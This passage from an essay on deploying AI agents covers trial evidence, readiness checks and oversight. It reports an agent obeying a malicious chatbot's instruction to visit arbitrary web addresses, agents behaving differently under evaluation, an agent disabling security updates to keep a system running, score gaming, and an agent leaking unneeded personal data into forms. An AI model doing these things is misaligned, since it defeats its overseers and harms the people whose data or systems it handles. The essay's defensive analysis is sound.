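A new model may find routes that the old one missed, as the UK's AI Security Institute discovered when it kept the internet access it had judged acceptable for earlier models. A new tool makes new mistakes possible. If the translator's agent gains the ability to send mail, its 300 earlier runs can't show how often it will send a message to the wrong person, because it couldn't send any then. New data alone can also cause problems, as Summer Yue found when she moved her agent from a test inbox to her real one.

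IMDA wants organisations to define in advance which changes trigger a review. A small edit to the instructions may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. The old result still gives some reason for optimism, but the operator should restart the count and supervise the agent more closely for a while. This is harder with hosted models, because the provider may update them without the operator noticing. Where possible, the operator should choose a fixed version and record it with the trial's results.

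The 3/*n* rule applies only to tasks drawn from the same mix as those in the trial, but an attacker chooses the input most likely to cause a failure. If none of the 300 emails in a trial contained an attack, the trial gives no upper limit on how often attacks succeed.

Google and several Singapore government bodies tested agents that operate a web browser. One agent checked the safety of other companies' chatbots, so the testers built a malicious chatbot that told the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses. The agent sometimes did so. A trial with only non-malicious chatbots could not have revealed this problem.

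The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Supervised real work is probably better evidence of how an agent will behave than a test it can recognize, provided the operator can undo whatever goes wrong.

### Product, operator and task

A good trial result reflects the readiness of the product, the operator and the task, so operators should check each one separately before treating the agent as ready. The product is ready if its limits hold, its makers fix flaws promptly and its stop switch works. The operator is ready if they can set those limits, judge the agent's output and recover from its mistakes. The task is ready if someone can check the result and errors do little harm or are easy to reverse.

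Any one of these conditions can be missing while the others are met. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto, Chad Kunsman, who normally lets Claude Code's automated reviewer approve actions. With that reviewer and the company's proxy in place, both the product and the operator seem ready for ordinary work. But when the task involves live systems that customers depend on, Kunsman checks each tool call himself, because a mistake there could be catastrophic.

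The operator is the weak point when the translator uses a coding agent to build her invoicing website, because she can't read code. The product and the task may both be ready, since the agent runs in a sandbox and an error in a small website is easy to fix. The draft step protects her when the agent writes an email, because she can judge the email, but approving code she doesn't understand adds almost no protection. IMDA also notes that people who build software by describing what they want may lack the skill to review what the agent produces. She needs someone else to review the website before it handles real customers' data.

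Sometimes an agent isn't ready for a task that looks modest. In the same tests by Google and Singapore's agencies, an agent helped people apply for social assistance. The testers gave it some personal details that the application didn't need, and it included them in a significant number of cases. A sandbox or an allow list would not have helped, because the form was an approved destination. The agent had the right access but wasn't good enough at judging what to leave out.

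A company's attack tests are evidence about its product and a training course is evidence about the operator, but neither shows that a payment can be reversed. If a security expert completes 300 clean runs with an agent, that doesn't show that a beginner would notice when the agent fails.

### How fast to move

The six agencies think organisations should move slowly. They conclude that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They assume that monitoring can't be relied on to catch serious harm in time, because agents can act faster than people can watch and may use tools that operate outside the monitored area. If so, the safest course is to choose tasks where an unnoticed failure would matter little. The state of NIST's work suggests that standards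 for agents have not matured much since May.

Some firms already run agents for hours without supervision. At Nuro, the self-driving technology company, Vorwerck reports that an engineer started an agent at 10 pm and found three proposed code changes when it finished at 5 am. Leaving the agent unsupervised assumes that its work is reversible, which is reasonable because engineers can reject a proposed change before it takes effect. It also assumes that two kinds of monitoring are enough overnight: an automated reviewer that blocks dangerous actions, and a measurable score that the agent uses to judge whether its experiments are working. The score is the weaker of the two because an agent can raise it in a way that defeats its purpose, just as the agent in the six agencies' example kept a system running by disabling its security updates. The engineers who read the proposals in the morning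 still have to check how the agent got its result.

Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* sets out a third position. Jim Gumbley, an information security officer at the technology consultancy, argues that an agent needs real permissions to do valuable work and that "there's no magic sandbox" that removes all the risk. He concludes that companies should learn to detect abnormal behaviour and intervene, which assumes that they can notice harm in time to limit it. Gumbley admitted in February 2026 that the tools for this were immature, and he advised against connecting such agents to sensitive data or high-stakes operations for the time being.

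In practice, the three positions are closer than they sound. Kunsman checks changes to live systems by hand, the Nuro engineer personally reviews comments that his agent writes to colleagues, and Gumbley's advice for February was almost the same as the agencies'. They disagree mainly about important work where mistakes can be undone, such as code that a person will review or records with a good backup. The firms have the better argument here, because under a rule that allows only low-risk tasks, operators would give up much useful work to prevent damage they can repair.

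For that kind of work, the operator needs to notice a mistake before it can no longer be undone. A company that takes 15 hours to detect and respond to an incident, the average in Trellix's survey, has enough time if deletions are delayed by 48 hours, but not if outgoing email is delayed by only one hour. A leak of confidential data can't be undone however quickly it is noticed, so the agencies are right to want such data kept away from agents.

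A translator who checks her agent's log every evening can let it file invoices all day, because she can still move a misfiled invoice to the right folder that evening. She shouldn't let it send mail on a one-hour delay while she is with a client, because the mail could go out before she has a chance to stop it.
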